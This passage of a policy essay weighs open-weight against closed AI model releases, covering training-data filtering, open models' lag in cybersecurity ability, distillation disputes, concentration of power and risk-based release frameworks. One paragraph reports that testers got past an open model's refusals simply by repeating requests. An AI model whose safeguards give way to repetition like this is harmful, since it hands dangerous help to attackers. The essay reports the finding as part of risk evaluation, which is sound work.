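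OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues saw no clear drop in the model's biology scores. Filtering may have to be thorough to work. It is also probably harder for cybersecurity, because the knowledge that helps an attacker overlaps with ordinary programming.

*Deep Ignorance* also supports Raghavan's argument in another respect. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit that builds open models), AISI and Oxford wrote it, and they published their models and code so that others could improve on the method. Outsiders could not have run the experiment on a finished closed model, because the experiment depends on controlling the training data.

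### What closed weights buy

If open-weight models soon match closed ones, keeping weights private only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Researchers have estimated the delay in several ways:

| Source | Abilities compared | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
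| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The two groups use different tests, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of several months also means a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, but found it significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

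AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Half a year is useful to a bank that can update its systems next week, but much less useful to the volunteer maintainers who were still working through Glasswing's reports. AISI's researchers also found that the open models' safeguards barely hindered their tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after a few repeated requests.

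The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. This helps IBM's case against licensing. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing models no more capable than the open Chinese ones, it would give up the benefits of openness and prevent little misuse. This reasoning would not apply to an American model well ahead of any public one, because its developer's decision would determine whether criminals get its abilities this year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, treats managing open-weight models as a shared interest of governments, since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

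A company can copy some of the abilities of even a closed model through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

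If the official is right, closed developers spread their models' abilities by selling access, even though they guard the weights. They could contain a model better by giving fewer people access, but they would earn less from it. Distillation is also awkward for supporters of openness, because if much of open models' progress comes from closed ones, they are a less independent alternative than they appear.

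### Concentration of power

Raghavan's complaint about a small group of institutions is partly about who should have power over AI. In an essay for Fortune, Gil (2023), then his superior, warned of "consolidated control of AI" by a few companies, with "questionable oversight". This would be a danger even if the companies prevented all criminal use of their models. A company whose model answers questions for a billion people decides which topics the model will discuss, and can change that decision overnight. Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models let more people make such decisions. They also pointed out that if everyone builds on one model, a flaw in it can affect them all at once.

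Because an open-weight release is irreversible, the developer can't take the model away from a criminal, but this also protects users such as a newspaper or a small country from losing access. Any policy that makes dangerous models easy to recall also gives somebody the power to recall models that aren't dangerous.

But open weights spread power only to a limited extent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most people who want a strong open model depend on a few companies continuing to give theirs away. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have funding trouble, possibly before the end of the year. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. Wladawsky-Berger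 (2023), who once led IBM's work on Linux, quoted a paper that accused companies of using openness as a "rhetorical wand" to protect their positions.

The danger of concentrated power is a good reason to want capable open-weight models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones immediately. A newspaper with a model six months behind the best still has a real alternative to OpenAI, and defenders have had those six months to prepare for criminals who use the same model.

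### From Granite to the largest models

Granite 3.0 came in versions with two and eight billion parameters, according to *The Man Behind IBM's AI Resurrection* (2025). Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. That is 350 times as many as the larger Granite. The case for publishing Granite rests mostly on its low marginal risk, and IBM can't assume that Kimi K3's marginal risk is also low without testing it.

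Small models may not stay harmless. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued. A sensible rule would therefore be based on what a model can do after someone has altered it, whatever its size.

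Raghavan's remark that openness comes in degrees could be the start of such a rule, although he was talking about definitions, not misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders can't use at all to models whose weights, data and code are public, with no restrictions on use. At levels in between, a developer can sell access to a model or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein and Sharma, two legal scholars, argue that the components of an AI system should be judged separately because a single scale of openness suits AI badly.

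But publishing weights is a much bigger step than the others. A licence that forbids weapons research will not stop someone who intends to break the law, so a developer that publishes its weights makes them available to criminals too. Lesser degrees of openness can help a developer delay this step, or get some of the benefits without taking it, but the developer can't undo it once the weights are published.

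The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests basing the level of scrutiny on what a model adds to existing capabilities. A release that only let people do what they can already do cheaply would need little extra testing. One that surpassed the best closed models would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. Raghavan could accept all of this and still want the benchmarks and audit methods to be public. He would also have to accept that some models might fail, and that their developers should then keep the weights private. New's two recommendations for IBM do not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold the weights.
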